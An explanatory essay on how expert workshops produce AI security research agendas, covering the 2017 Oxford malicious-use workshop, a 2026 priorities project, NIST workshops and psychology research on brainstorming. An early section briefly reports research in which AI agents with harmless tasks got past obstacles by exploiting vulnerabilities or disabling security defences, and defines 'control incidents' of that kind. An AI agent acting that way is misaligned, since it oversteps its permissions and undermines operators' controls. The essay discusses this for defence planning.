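# Expert workshops as a source of research agendas for AI security

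## What is a workshop-based research agenda, and when is one useful?

A workshop-based research agenda is a published list of questions or projects that invited experts helped collect, and usually rank, at a one- or two-day meeting. Researchers, governments and funders use such lists to decide what to work on in AI security. An early one appeared in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. A recent one is *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues. It came from a project that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran with the US research institute RAND.

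AI security means protecting people and systems from attacks that use AI, and protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and misuse. A criminal who phones an employee using a synthetic copy of the boss's voice is using AI to attack a person. In data poisoning, which is an attack on an AI system, someone adds doctored examples to a model's training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

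The attacker can also be an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own with real tools, such as a command line or a company's internal software. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents with harmless tasks ran into an obstacle and got past it by exploiting a vulnerability or disabling a security defence. US agencies now have a name for the case where nobody asked for this. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an outside adversary directed the action. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term for AI in several recent US government documents.)

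Agendas differ in what they count as part of the field. Brundage and colleagues include drones, propaganda and state surveillance, but only where a person or organisation meant to undermine someone's security, so an AI agent that misbehaves without being told to is outside their scope. Gekker and colleagues cover only the overlap of AI and cybersecurity, which includes the misbehaving agent but excludes most of the drones and propaganda. Anyone interpreting differences between the two rankings has to account for scope first.

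An intervention is a deliberate step meant to make attacks rarer, harder or less harmful. It can be a tool, a standard, an institution, a law or a research project. Examples include a chip that prevents copying of the model stored on it and a change to the legal definition of hacking. A candidate is an intervention or research project that someone has put forward for ranking. A research agenda is the published list of questions or projects that its writers think others should take up, often in order of priority. The writers rarely promise to do the work themselves. Brundage and colleagues wrote that they mainly wanted to point to areas for further investigation, and that the next steps would need commitment and money from people with the relevant expertise.

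### From scope to publication

Most of these projects go through roughly the same steps.

1. The organisers fix a scope. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, considered only AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, and left out indirect threats such as mass unemployment.
2. They invite people, mostly through professional networks, and try for a spread of sectors and specialisms.
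3. They send reading in advance. A typical packet holds the agenda, some background, a starter list of candidates and instructions for scoring.
4. Participants generate ideas, often in small groups with a facilitator and a note-taker.
5. The organisers merge duplicates. This takes more judgement than it sounds. Sharing threat intelligence with AI companies and building a body through which companies share incident reports could be one candidate or two, and the choice affects how many places on the list the idea can take.
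6. Participants rank the candidates, by a vote (as in Oxford) or with numerical scores (as in the 2026 project).
7. A team of authors drafts the text and adds research of its own.
8. Reviewers read the draft. Brundage and colleagues sent theirs to everyone who had attended and to further specialists. RAND gave the 2026 draft to independent reviewers and asked them, among other things, whether the authors' commercial interests had influenced the recommendations.
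9. The authors publish.

The order varies. Some organisers interview experts before the meeting to build the starter list, and some collect further scores afterwards. But drafting nearly always comes after ranking, so the text may go well beyond what the experts judged.

### The medium term

An agenda also needs a time horizon, some idea of when its interventions are supposed to help. Brundage and colleagues called theirs the medium term, which they defined as five or more years ahead (2023 at the earliest, for a report from February 2018). In this period, malicious uses of AI are common and people routinely defend against them, but AI has not yet advanced enough to "fully obviate the need for human input in either attack or defense".

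The definition therefore combines a date with a condition. In ordinary planning, "medium term" is only a date, so it arrives whatever happens. Here, the condition can delay the period if malicious AI spreads slowly, or end it early if AI stops needing people. On a strict reading, the medium term might never happen, because attacks could become fully automatic before defences had spread.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) gives a good reason to make human input the cut-off, though its subject is the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, not this definition. Sophisticated cyberattacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of skilled labour, and that labour has limited what even capable states can do with them. An AI system that ran an attack from start to finish would remove that limit. Defences that work by wasting an attacker's time, or by frightening or catching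 the people involved, would presumably also lose much of their value.

Work that takes years needs both halves of the definition, the date and the condition. For a copy-proof chip, researchers have to produce a reference design, manufacturers have to adopt it, and AI companies have to buy the result. By then it matters little whether the chip would have stopped the thieves who were active when the project began. The date lets a funder judge whether a four-year project can finish in time. The condition describes the attackers the chip will face and helps the funder notice if events have moved faster than expected. Brundage and colleagues were modest about how much foresight this provides, warning that even a stable-looking balance between attack and defence might not last long.

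### What a workshop can produce

People cite "the workshop" as the authority for quite different kinds of document, and the documents deserve different amounts of trust.

Proceedings record a discussion. In May 2026, more than 400 people met to discuss how to manage incidents that involve AI systems. NIST published the stakeholders' views and the main findings in November, as announced in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). A document like this is good evidence of what people in the field were worried about, but it commits nobody to a course of action. It can also be slow to appear. Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026), the full record of an April 2025 meeting, came out sixteen months later, in August 2026.

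A consensus text, whose wording the participants accept, carries more weight than proceedings, but it can include only what the most reluctant participant will accept. Neither of the two AI security agendas is a consensus text. Brundage and colleagues state that not all the Oxford participants necessarily endorse the findings, and that the co-authors still disagreed on many points. The 2026 agenda has a similar disclaimer about the contributors thanked in it.

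Participants do not need to agree to produce a ranked list. The organisers collect separate judgements and combine them, typically by taking an average. This is quick, and it keeps a loud participant from dictating the result, at least if people score before they talk. However, the published order may not match any participant's opinion.

Other reports have a named author and were only informed by a workshop. One example is *Tipping the Scales*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Withers, its author, thanks the participants in a 2024 CNAS workshop on the topic, along with many people who commented on drafts or helped in other ways. The report ends with seven recommendations to policymakers, such as better security at leading AI developers and clearer rules on liability for cyber harms. CNAS notes that its publications reflect the views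 of their authors alone. The workshop may have shaped all of those recommendations or none, so citing them as the choices of an expert panel would be a mistake.

Real documents mix these types. In the 2026 agenda, the experts' scores determined which topics were included and how they ranked. Individual specialists then wrote the chapters, including the specific project proposals, from their own knowledge and research. The panel's authority therefore covers the choice and ranking of topics, but not necessarily the projects proposed under them.

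### Workshops that comment on a draft

Some workshops look similar but gather feedback on guidance instead of setting a research agenda. For example, NIST is writing a Cyber AI Profile, a guide that applies its existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published a concept paper in February 2025 and held a workshop on it in April. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025), by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, followed in December. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST held a second workshop in January 2026 to discuss the draft, and received more than 1,400 comments from that workshop and the public comment period combined.

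Participants at such a meeting respond to an existing text, and its owner decides whether to accept their objections and additions. NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that participants at the April 2025 workshop called for a separate focus area on sensitive data. The December draft still had three focus areas, none of them on data, possibly because NIST has a separate project on data governance. At an agenda workshop, participants' proposals and votes determine much of the list, so participants have more influence and the choice of whom to invite is more delicate.

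### Why ask a room of experts?

The most obvious reason to use a workshop is that there is little evidence on new defences. Nobody can compare break-in statistics with and without a safeguard that hasn't been built yet, and many of the attacks are new as well. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2018 that many of their own concerns about AI in cyberattacks were still hypothetical. Funders still have to spend their money, so they rely on informed judgement. But the lack of evidence also makes a workshop's ranking hard to check.

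Knowledge is also split between professions. Machine learning researchers know how models behave and fail, while security practitioners know how intruders get into real systems. Gekker and colleagues argue that work on agents as attackers needs both kinds of knowledge, because a project that lacks either tends to be too abstract to use or too narrow to anticipate new threats. The Oxford participants worried about the gap between technical people and government. Policymakers who do not understand the technology may write bad rules, and researchers who fear bad rules or damage to their field's reputation may avoid the subject, leaving policymakers no better informed. In 2025, participants in NIST's workshop were still asking for ways to close the knowledge gap between AI and cybersecurity experts. A survey could gather each group's opinions more cheaply, but a meeting lets a security engineer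 immediately tell a model developer why an idea would fail.

Finally, some of the relevant knowledge is confidential. Companies are reluctant to disclose weaknesses in their own systems, and governments classify what they know about foreign intelligence services. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their count of existing projects, which relied mainly on public sources, may have missed proprietary and confidential work. A workshop held under the Chatham House Rule, as both the Oxford and the 2026 workshops were, helps a little because participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. An official can then say that a proposal duplicates work already under way without being publicly named as the source. However, classified information stays classified, and outside readers cannot trace a claim to the person who made it or to that person's interests.

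A workshop helps little when a test would settle the question. To find out whether a particular agent can get round a particular safeguard, it is better to have a team of hired attackers try than to poll fourteen people. A ranking also works badly when its readers face very different choices. The December draft of the Cyber AI Profile gave each security outcome one of three priority levels, but commenters found the levels unclear and asked for better terms, better definitions or an extra level. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), a paper for a working session that April, NIST preferred to drop the priorities altogether. It reasoned that a hospital and a retailer do not need to do the same things first, and that AI changes so fast that a fixed order could soon make the document out of date. A research funder with one budget and a list of proposals does not have the first problem, but its ranking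 could go out of date just as easily.

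## How did the 2017 Oxford workshop produce its agenda?

The Oxford workshop, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", took place on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, chaired it with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). A year later, they and 24 co-authors published the agenda in a report. Most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from a short appendix to the report, which describes the two days and lists the participants.

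Avin explained why they called the meeting in the Future of Life Institute's *Navigating AI Safety* (2018), a podcast interview from the month after publication. Specialists were already studying malicious AI one field at a time: hacking, drones, political manipulation. Avin and Brundage thought that nobody was asking what the technology made possible across all of these fields. They also found too few channels between AI researchers and either cybersecurity people or political scientists. (The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, had helped to fund the report, so this was a friendly interview.)

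### Two days and a year

The first day began with background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon the participants split into groups twice, first to discuss areas of security and attack scenarios, then to discuss possible defences. The whole meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule.

On the second day, a smaller group returned to discuss next steps. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable (a reasonable effort would probably make progress). The vote was meant to focus the writing and was not presented to readers as a ranking.

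The writing then took "almost a year of sustained work" with colleagues, according to three of the co-authors in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). The text drew on notes from the discussions and on the authors' research before and after the meeting. The draft went to the attendees and some outside specialists, which gave participants a chance to object, although the authors concede that they could not capture everyone's perspective.

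The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calls the result a "peer-reviewed paper" on its website. The appendix describes only the circulation of the draft, though readers may take the label to mean review by anonymous journal referees. Attendees are good at noticing when an author has misreported a discussion, but they are less likely to question the assumptions it started from.

### Who was in the room

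The published list of participants has 36 names. Eight people gave FHI as an affiliation and three gave CSER, so nearly a third came from two of the three institutes that organised the event. The other organiser was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Seven people worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft, including one who was also at FHI. The rest included Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge; Peter Eckersley of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF); Rebecca Crootof of Yale Law School; and a venture capitalist.

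According to the Future of Humanity Institute's notice of the event, the organisers invited experts from cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The last two fields are hard to find on the list of participants, where nobody gives a police force, an intelligence agency or a government department as an affiliation. Affiliations are imperfect evidence, since an academic may have spent years advising the police, but few of the people who would have to investigate these crimes seem to have attended.

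The workshop also had no participants from companies whose main business was cybersecurity, social media or chips, although political manipulation takes up a third of the report's threat analysis and secure chips are among its more ambitious proposals. Nearly all the participants worked in Britain or the United States. The authors may have been aware of these gaps, because one of their general recommendations was to involve more people, including national security experts, businesses that use AI, ethicists and the general public.

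They also recruited some of the missing expertise. Sixteen of the 26 authors had attended the workshop, along with twenty people who were not authors. The other ten authors do not appear on the attendee list. Two of them, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, worked at the cybersecurity company Endgame, and another, Thomas Zeitzoff of American University, had published on social media and conflict. Adding them presumably improved the report, but it also meant that people with no vote in Oxford helped write the agenda. Vice confused the authors with the attendees, reporting that 26 leading AI researchers had met in Oxford.

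### Eighteen topics in four areas

The report opens its chapter on interventions with four broad recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, AI researchers should take misuse seriously, the field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and the discussion should include more kinds of people. The research agenda follows, with four priority areas and 18 sub-areas.

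| Priority area | Sub-areas |
|---|---|
| Learning from and with the cybersecurity community | Red teaming (having experts attack a system to find its weaknesses); formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified); confidential reporting of AI vulnerabilities; forecasting of security-relevant capabilities; security testing tools; secure hardware |
| Exploring different openness models | Risk assessment before publication; central access licensing (customers use a model remotely but never receive it); sharing sensitive results only within a trusted group; lessons from other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses |
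| Promoting a culture of responsibility | Ethics education; ethical statements and standards; protection for whistleblowers; more balanced narratives about AI |
| Developing technological and policy solutions | Privacy protection; wide distribution of AI-based defences; monitoring of hardware, talent, code and data; other laws and regulations |

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* numbers its research areas but does not rank them or their sub-areas by importance. Each organisation was therefore free to emphasise the ones it preferred. OpenAI's announcement emphasised risk assessment before publication and selective sharing of research. EFF instead wrote about the danger of running important AI systems on insecure computers, and did not mention restricting publication.

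Openness was the most delicate of the four areas. AI researchers normally published their methods and often their code. Computer security researchers, by contrast, already had a custom of keeping a serious flaw quiet until the developer had time to fix it. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should also delay or withhold some findings. They proposed no rule, but they warned against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy that really served a company's competitive position.

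Central access licensing is an example of the trade-offs they had in mind. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can limit how fast customers use it and ban harmful uses in its terms, which makes it harder to send scam messages in bulk. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct the model by studying its answers, and well-intentioned researchers lose access to the underlying technology too.

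### From a topic to a research question

A sub-area such as "secure hardware" is too vague to work on. Appendix B is meant to fix this by giving researchers background and open questions as a starting point. Its contents only loosely match the main list of 18 sub-areas. It has no section on forecasting, whistleblowers or the wide distribution of defences, but it has one on paying bounties to people who find flaws in AI systems, a topic that is not on the list.

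The section on secure hardware begins with the observation that developers increasingly train and run AI on specialised chips. Securing those chips should be easier than replacing all the world's ordinary processors. Workshop participants discussed adding security features to the chips. One possibility was a chip that would release a trained model only after deleting the original. This would control the number of copies, which matters if the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

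*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes other possible features, such as built-in access restrictions and audits. A company could also hard-code certain rules into a chip that stops working if someone tampers with it, and so make a believable promise to run its system safely. But a manufacturer could sabotage its own product, secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and the report cites no known secure processors developed specifically for AI.

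Eight questions follow. Some are for engineers:

- What are the specific security requirements of AI systems?
- How well would existing secure processor designs protect an AI system from tampering?
- How could a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a processor, work for AI?

Other hardware questions on the agenda are about money. They include whether the changing threat would give companies enough reason to overhaul their hardware, what would encourage them to adopt a secure design, and how to make such chips affordable or get people to buy them despite the price. Another question is how anyone could enforce hardware safety requirements when vendors work in many countries and have competing incentives, including an interest in surveillance. The broadest question is whether AI-specific secure processors could or should exist.

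The questions vary a lot in how ready they are for research. A graduate student could start now on the one about existing designs by running a model on a secure processor, attacking the processor and measuring how much its protection slows the model down. "Could or should such processors exist?" is closer to a theme for another workshop. The paper suggests no methods, budgets or order of work, so a funder would still have to turn the questions into projects.

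### The topic that participants doubted

Formal verification is one of the few topics on which the workshop report describes participants' general reaction. Engineers had already proved that some complicated programs work as intended, including the CompCert compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and seL4, the core of an operating system. Participants expressed "substantial skepticism" about doing the same for AI, given how complex some modern systems are.

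Appendix B explains two of the difficulties. The number of possible states grows so quickly with a system's size that checking them all becomes impractical. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the system is supposed to do. That is easy for a program that sorts numbers, because everyone agrees on what "sorted" means, but the desired properties of an AI system are often hard to specify in advance.

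*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* still kept verification on the agenda, but in a more modest form. It suggested proving properties of parts of a system, such as its security protocols or its hardware, where the industry had used formal methods for decades. It also pointed to early methods for checking neural networks for adversarial examples within a limited range of inputs. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the system misclassify them.

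This is a sensible compromise, but it is hard to reconcile with a vote on what seemed useful and tractable, because a measure that the participants doubted should have lost support on tractability. Perhaps enough voters thought the potential benefit outweighed the low chance of success. Or perhaps the authors thought the participants were too pessimistic and added the topic themselves.

### Who wins in the medium term?

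The report also contains an argument about the medium term, when attacks and defences that use AI are both common but still need some human input. Brundage and colleagues present their claims as hypotheses and do not attribute them to the workshop.

They start with what attackers can obtain. If AI researchers kept publishing openly for another five years, attackers would become significantly more capable. Restricting access to code would help only partly, because some people would not comply and a well-funded attacker could steal it.

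AI also helps defenders, since one good spam filter can protect millions of people. But some defences cost a lot, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that using drones to catch hostile drones in the air might be prohibitively expensive. Governments and large corporations have the most to lose and would get the new defences first. The paper therefore considers the most destructive attacks, such as one on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, to be the least likely.

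Small businesses, poorer states and individuals would have to wait until someone built protection into ordinary products or offered it cheaply. Big technology companies were the most likely to do this, which would make their customers more dependent on them. The wait would be longer if every kind of attack needed its own defence, so a single method of authenticating photographs, video and audio would be more useful than a separate tool for each.

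The authors conclude that defence is likely to win where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits existing incentives. A software company that uses AI to find flaws in its own products before attackers do meets all three conditions. Internet-connected gadgets often fail the last one. When attackers hijack thousands of them to knock a website offline, the website's owner suffers but cannot make the gadgets more secure.

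They expected people to be much harder to protect from manipulation than machines from intrusion. Avin said in the Future of Life Institute interview that "you cannot just download a patch to everyone's psychology." Avin described an experiment by the security company ZeroFOX, in which a program inferred people's interests from their tweets and sent each of them a tailored message with a link. Avin recalled that about 30 per cent clicked, far more than with ordinary phishing, where a criminal sends the same crude message to everyone. Tailoring used to take so much work that criminals saved it for a few valuable targets, but software reduces that work enough for them to use it on anyone.

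Education would help, but slowly, and Avin thought it unfair to leave the burden with the public. Attacks of this kind might also be hard to trace, in which case the authors expected a steady run of small and medium-sized attacks that would erode people's trust in each other and in their governments.

If the argument is right, an agenda is most useful for defences that companies have too little incentive to build, because they will build the others without being told. But the second-day group voted on usefulness and tractability, and a defence that the industry was going to adopt anyway could score well on both.

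### What readers cannot check

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* does not include vote totals. It also does not state how many people voted, how the organisers chose the second-day group, or whether participants voted separately on usefulness and tractability. The Chatham House Rule did not prevent publishing totals, since totals without names identify nobody. The paper also omits the measures that the group rejected, so a reader who notices a missing defence cannot tell whether the experts considered and rejected it or never thought of it.

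The workshop's contribution is just as hard to separate from the later research. The chapter on interventions and Appendix B attribute a view to the participants only a handful of times. The clearest endorsement is for red teaming, which participants considered "clearly valuable". Some material must have come after the workshop, because the report discusses deepfakes (videos with one person's face swapped for another's), which became widespread only in late 2017.

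The authors' choice of scope mattered as much as anything the participants voted on. Some attendees thought the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that control it, and FHI's notice listed the ownership and regulation of advanced AI among the topics for discussion. But the authors had decided to cover only direct malicious use, so this concern has no priority area of its own. It gets a brief mention in Appendix B, in the section on central access licensing, a proposal that would give a few providers more power. The authors do not say how many attendees held this view or whether anyone proposed a measure to address it.

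### Criticism at the time

The report got a lot of press coverage, not all of it positive. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, Simonite (2018) called it an "unpleasant and sometimes lurid laundry list" of malicious uses.

The criticism that bears most directly on the method came from the technology research firm GigaOm. In security work, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its impact, and *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report* (2018) argues that Brundage and colleagues estimate neither. They mostly call possible disasters "plausible", which gives nobody a reason to deal with one before another. The article concludes that the report is a "non-scientific work in progress".

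This seems largely right. A defence is useful only if the attack it stops is likely or damaging, so everyone who voted in Oxford must have had some estimate of risk in mind, but nobody had to write it down. Any probabilities for attacks that had not yet happened would have been guesses, and precise figures might have made those guesses look more reliable than they were. Still, even rough ranges would have given critics something specific to dispute.

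GigaOm is less convincing on the authors' motives. It claims that three of the four recommendations are requests for more priority, and potentially more money, for AI-related research. None of the four mentions money, although the authors write elsewhere that extra funding would help.

Other critics doubted that AI was the real problem. In one of the report's scenarios, a cleaning robot slips into the German finance ministry, recognises the minister's face and sets off a bomb. The columnist Kenan Malik pointed out in The Guardian's *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018) that a ministry that fails to check for explosives is just as vulnerable to a human bomber. He also objected to restricting some research findings to a select few. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, found the scenario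 helpful because it suggests a policy, the registration of robots. Malik's argument is stronger, at least on priorities, because almost any scenario suggests some policy, and checking for explosives would stop both kinds of bomber.

Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University called the report "really valuable" in Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018), but regretted that it did not separate the aspects of personal data misuse that governments can regulate from those they cannot. The report's Appendix B lists many legal questions, including whether software that phones people should have to identify itself as non-human, but answers few of them.

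The closest thing to a reply is a podcast interview in which Avin apologised for the "somewhat gloomy perspective" and said that almost all the authors were fairly or very optimistic about AI. Avin said that a report written when electricity was new, about how many people it would electrocute, would also have made sad reading, and added that at least half of the report was about solutions. GigaOm had counted 38 pages on what could go wrong and only 15 on preventing it, but it apparently excluded Appendix B, with some 20 pages of research questions, as back matter. With those pages included, the two parts are about equal in length.

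None of this answers the complaint about probabilities. Avin did make a concession on the definition of "malicious", which requires a deliberate attempt to cause harm. The interview took place during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had exploited Facebook users' data, and Avin could not say whether that case fell within the report's scope.

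## How do workshops draw ideas out of experts?

A ranking can only include ideas that somebody proposed, so the stage in which participants come up with ideas limits everything after it. The Oxford organisers recorded little about this stage, except that participants split into groups to discuss attacks and then defences. The organisers of several later workshops described it more fully. They had to decide whether people should write before talking, whether to begin with threats or defences, what prompts to use, whom to invite, and how to turn the notes into a list. Psychologists have compared writing alone with talking in groups since the 1950s. The evidence on the other choices is weaker and comes mainly from particular workshops.

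### Write first, then talk

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments met online to discuss autonomous cyber defence, meaning software that monitors a computer network and responds to intruders by itself. Such software can be created with reinforcement learning, in which a program practises on a simulated network and collects points for good results. It might lose two points whenever an attacker takes over a machine, and one point for restoring a machine, since that also has drawbacks. The specialists wanted to know how to build these simulations so that what the program learns also works on a real network.

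*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) describes a workshop with three sessions: one on the weaknesses of existing simulations, one on design and testing, and one on best practice and open problems. In each session, participants first answered guiding questions independently on a shared online whiteboard. They then discussed the answers while facilitators noted where people agreed and what they stressed. Afterwards the organisers did a thematic analysis, searching the notes for recurring concerns. Participants could also add comments or text to the paper.

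This suits a field in which much of the know-how is in people's heads. Hicks and colleagues warn, for example, that a program trained without simulated ordinary users may learn to defend the network by disrupting everybody's work. People presumably learn this kind of thing by getting it wrong. But thematic analysis favours points that several people make, so a warning from the only person who has seen a certain failure may look like a stray remark, even if it is the most useful note on the board. Answers on a shared whiteboard are also independent only if people can't, or don't, read each other's notes while they write.

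The case for having experts write down ideas before discussing them comes from experiments in which people working separately usually produced more ideas between them than the same number working as a group. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, had claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958, the psychologists Taylor, Berry and Block gave people 12 minutes to brainstorm, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many ideas as the groups had produced. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. People working alone did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

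Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. They first suspected that people in a group might let others do the work. They gave 48 German school students 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Some expected the researchers to judge them individually, others as a group of four. Students who expected individual judgement produced more ideas, but even then a talking group averaged only 32 different ideas, compared with 84 for four students working separately. The students working separately also had more good ideas (13 against 3). An idea counted as good if a rater gave it the top mark for originality or feasibility and at least the second-best mark for the other.

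The next possible explanation was fear of being judged. Students working alone produced about 26 ideas per topic, instead of about 47, when they believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or that a class would watch the recording. But when Diehl and Stroebe introduced this fear in both group and solitary sessions, most of the gap in output between them remained.

The last experiment tested the effect of waiting for a turn to speak. Students sat in separate rooms with microphones and a panel of lights that showed when somebody else was talking. In some sessions they could speak only when all the lights were off, and in others they could ignore the lights.

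| Condition | Average number of different ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Taking turns roughly halved the number of ideas the students produced, even when they couldn't hear each other. They weren't short of time, because the ordinary groups talked for only 73 per cent of the session. It is less clear why waiting reduces output so much. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, or that they relax when someone else is talking. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, that the delay interferes with thinking of ideas in the first place.

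The experiments were small, with only three groups in each condition of the last one, and the participants were students with no special knowledge of the topic. Still, the effect is large and has been found elsewhere. In *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a master's thesis with 171 psychology students in groups of three, groups that waited less produced significantly more ideas, while outside evaluation made no significant difference.

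For expert workshops, though, I would not rule out inhibition so quickly.

Diehl and Stroebe describe a study by Collaros and Anderson (1969) in which people who believed that everyone else in their group was experienced produced the fewest ideas, while those told nothing about anyone's experience produced the most. Diehl and Stroebe thought the former might have considered their own contributions unnecessary. Whatever the reason, the finding may apply to expert workshops, where every participant is surrounded by experts.

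The advice that Diehl and Stroebe drew from all this was to have people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. A procedure that does this already existed. According to *Ideometrics*, the American management scholars Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson introduced the nominal group technique in the late 1960s and early 1970s, partly to stop outspoken people from dominating meetings. (The name is confusing. In the brainstorming experiments, a "nominal group" is a set of people who never meet, whereas the technique is a way of running a meeting.)

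*How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* sets out four stages:

1. Participants spend up to 20 minutes writing down ideas in silence, in response to one or two questions that they received in advance.
2. They take turns to read out one idea at a time. The facilitator records each idea word for word, without discussion, until nobody has any more.
3. The group discusses the ideas to make sure that everyone understands them.
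4. Participants vote, by ranking or rating the ideas.

Participants have to wait again in the second stage, but by then their ideas are on paper, so they can't forget them. This stage also takes a long time in a large group, which is probably one reason for the recommended maximum of seven participants. With 25 people and five ideas each, reading out every idea at one minute apiece would take more than two hours. The cyber defence specialists avoided this by posting notes on a whiteboard, but that method doesn't guarantee shy participants a turn to speak.

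Van de Ven and Delbecq tested the nominal group technique in 1974, in an experiment summarised in a student's blog post, *The effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting group decision making processes* (2014). They divided 420 people into 60 groups of seven and asked them to define the job of a part-time student dormitory counsellor. Twenty groups used the nominal group technique, 20 held ordinary discussions, and 20 used Delphi, in which participants answer questionnaires without meeting. Both structured methods produced significantly more unique ideas than discussion, with no significant difference between the two. Participants were more satisfied with the nominal group technique than with either alternative, which matters to an organiser who hopes busy people will come back.

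Generating more ideas does not guarantee that people will choose better ones. In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) had people generate ideas, alone or in groups, and then select from them. People working alone produced more ideas, and more original ones, though they were less feasible. But the ideas they selected were no better than those the groups selected, and neither set of people selected significantly better than chance. In a later review, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) reported that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. A workshop that votes on tractability deliberately encourages some of this preference, so its organizers should expect to lose some of the unusual ideas that participants generated.

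Discussion can also fail to bring out information that only some participants have, which is a more serious problem when they come from different fields. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose between three fictional candidates for student president. One candidate was the best on the full evidence, and when every member had read all of it, 83 per cent of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of the best candidate's good points, but the four together had them all. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

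Discussions tend to cover what everyone knew beforehand, partly because of probability. Suppose that each member of a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, but a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. The discussion can therefore miss what individual specialists could add. Private notes help because each person writes before the group has settled on a subject, but they don't ensure that the others will take an unfamiliar point seriously once it is on the board.

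### Threats or defences?

At some workshops experts identify threats, and at others they propose responses. A well-known example of the first kind is the University College London workshop behind *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), by Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues. The researchers collected examples of possible crimes, then brought together people from universities, the police, defence, government and the private sector for two days. Participants rated 18 categories of crime by the harm to victims, the criminals' profit, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to defeat. They rated impersonation using fake audio or video among the most serious. They put "burglar bots", small robots that enter a house through the letterbox, near the bottom, partly because a cage over the letterbox would stop them.

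Spending should not simply follow the order of such a list, because threats rank higher when they are harder to defeat, and money spent on defences against them may achieve little. Suppose that fake phone calls cost a country £100 million a year and the best available detector would prevent 5 per cent of the losses. Another crime costs £30 million a year, and a simple fix would prevent half of it. The calls are the greater threat, but the detector would save £5 million and the fix would save £15 million.

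A defence can also work against several threats at once. A reliable way to verify callers would help against criminals who impersonate bosses, relatives or banks, even if each of those frauds ranked only in the middle of the list. To value a defence, a research funder would have to multiply the harm from each threat by the share the defence prevents, add up the results and subtract the cost. A ranking of threats provides, at best, the harm. The London ratings are still useful to the police, who need to know what to watch for, but a funder would need a second exercise to estimate how much harm each defence prevents and what it costs.

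Starting from defences avoids this problem, but people tend to propose what they already work on, and a threat for which nobody has a defence may get no proposals. The 2026 AI Security Priorities project included brainstorming and had its experts score interventions directly, so its results depended on starting with a good range of interventions.

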